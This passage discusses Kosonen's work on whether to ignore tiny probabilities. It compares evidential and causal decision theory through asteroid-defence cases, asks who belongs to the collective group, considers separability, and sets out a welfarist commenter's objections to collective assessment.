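*Evidential decision theory* gives a different kind of reason. It holds that an agent should judge an act by what she would expect to happen given that she chose it, including what her choice suggests about people like her. Under causal decision theory, she should consider only what the act causes. Suppose all 100,000 operators have the same training and reason the same way. If one of them launches, that is strong evidence that the others will too. On the evidential view, she should then compare a 99.3%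 chance of survival with almost none, and neither figure depends on a tiny probability. The reasoning works less well for operators who have little in common, and a donor's choice may be weak evidence about what most other people will do.

*On expected utility, part 1* considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving a thousand. It holds that if one makes this choice only once, an appeal to collective action among people who share one's values isn't enough to justify taking the 1% chance.

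### Who belongs to the group

An agent who adds up chances also has to decide whose chances to add. Kosonen asks whether small children, animals, AI systems and possible aliens count. One answer, from evidential decision theory, is to count others in proportion to how similar they are to the agent. Another is to count only people engaged in a joint project with her.

But defining the group too narrowly can bring the original problem back. In a second asteroid case, many planets each have one asteroid approaching and one defence system with a tiny chance of working. If all the operators launch, at least one planet will probably survive. But if each operator considers only her own planet, she will ignore her tiny chance of saving it, and all the planets will be lost. A very wide group has the opposite problem. With enough agents in the universe facing independent small probabilities, the combined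 probability will nearly always be above the threshold, so agents will almost never ignore a small probability.

Counting distant agents also violates *separability*, the principle that the ranking of options which affect only one part of the world shouldn't depend on what happens elsewhere. On this view, an operator who believes that hers is the only inhabited planet should save her fuel. If she learns that operators in distant galaxies have asteroids of their own to deal with, she should launch, although neither she nor they can affect the other. Jeffrey Sanford Russell has shown that separability conflicts with a plausible dominance principle, so other theories have trouble with it too. Kosonen points out that his proof uses a case where the near and distant results are correlated. In the operator's case, what she should do changes even though the results are independent, which may be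 worse.

It is also hard to see how anyone could find out how many small chances other agents face. An agent may think there is a tiny probability that the number is enormous. If she ignores that possibility, the group is small, and she was right to ignore it. If she doesn't ignore it, the group is large, and she was right not to, so either policy justifies itself. Kosonen leaves open whether the others only need to face similar choices, or whether enough of them must also be willing to act.

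A commenter on an online *Summary* of Kosonen's paper rejects collective assessment on more basic grounds. The commenter writes as a *welfarist consequentialist*, someone who judges options only by how well people's lives would go. Such a person compares the options she has, each with its own probabilities of better and worse results for the population. The chance that everyone together stops the asteroid isn't one of these probabilities, because she can't choose for everyone. To find it, she would have to examine options she doesn't have, which a welfarist seems to have no reason to do.

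The commenter considers two solutions, rule utilitarianism and evidential decision theory. Rule utilitarianism would tell an agent to avoid any procedure that leads to disaster when everyone follows it. But the agent doesn't choose what everyone follows, and adopting a procedure for that reason could lead to worse results by the agent's own standards. The philosopher Joseph Mendola has also argued that the requirement is too strict, since even ordinary consequentialists would fail it in a world where aliens or machines punished people for following consequentialism. The commenter finds evidential decision theory more plausible, but doubts that it makes enough difference unless an agent counts similar agents across a very large, perhaps infinite, multiverse. The commenter thinks we probably do live in such a multiverse, and so remains sympathetic to longtermism.

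Kosonen argues that the No Difference Argument fails whether or not critics accept collective assessment. If collective assessment is plausible, the donor shouldn't ignore the chance that her gift makes a difference, because the group's chance is large enough. If it isn't plausible, ignoring small probabilities leads to preventable collisions, so the donor shouldn't use a threshold at all. The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the threshold, the risk and the amount of money one counts as a single effort. The second half is stronger, because a welfarist who rejects collective assessment can't use it to excuse the threshold, and 100,000 welfarists with Buffon's threshold would let the asteroid hit. If they maximised the expected number of lives saved instead, each would launch, even if she had no idea how many others would.
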